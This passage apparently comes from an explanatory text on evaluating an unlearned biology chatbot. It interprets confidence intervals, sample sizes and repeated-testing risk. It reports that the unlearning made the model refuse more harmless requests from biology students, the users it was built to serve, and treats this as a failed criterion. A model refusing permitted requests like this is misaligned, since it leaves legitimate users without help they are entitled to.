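| Invented answers on other subjects | 1,500 | 6.0% | 6.4% | +0.4 (−0.5 to +1.3) | Rise of 2 | Pass |
| Harmful passages recognised | 400 | 88.0% | 87.0% | −1.0 (−3.6 to +1.6) | Fall of 3 | Undecided |

The model refuses more harmful requests, but it fails the criterion for harmless ones, because even the favourable end of the confidence interval is outside the allowed margin. Its ability to recognise harm doesn't change significantly, but the test doesn't rule out a loss of more than three points. If the true loss is one point and the models differ on 10% of passages, ruling out a loss that large would take about 1,550 passages.

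Accepting five points of inconvenience for four more points of safety could be reasonable, but the developer should have written down that trade before testing, including how many needless refusals one prevented harmful answer is worth. Otherwise the developer could use a gain in one property to justify almost any loss in another. Here most of the harmless requests came from biology students, the people the chatbot was meant to serve, so the developer doesn't release the model.

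The neutral controls refused 4.4% of the harmless requests on average, so most of the rise came from the unlearning. The developer adds harmless biology questions to the retain set and repeats the unlearning from the original model. It tests the result on new prompts, because reusing the old ones would make a lucky pass more likely. If each attempt has a 5% chance of passing wrongly, ten independent attempts have a 40% chance of at least one wrong pass. Meanwhile, the university keeps the original model in service and adds a filter that blocks requests for hazardous biology.
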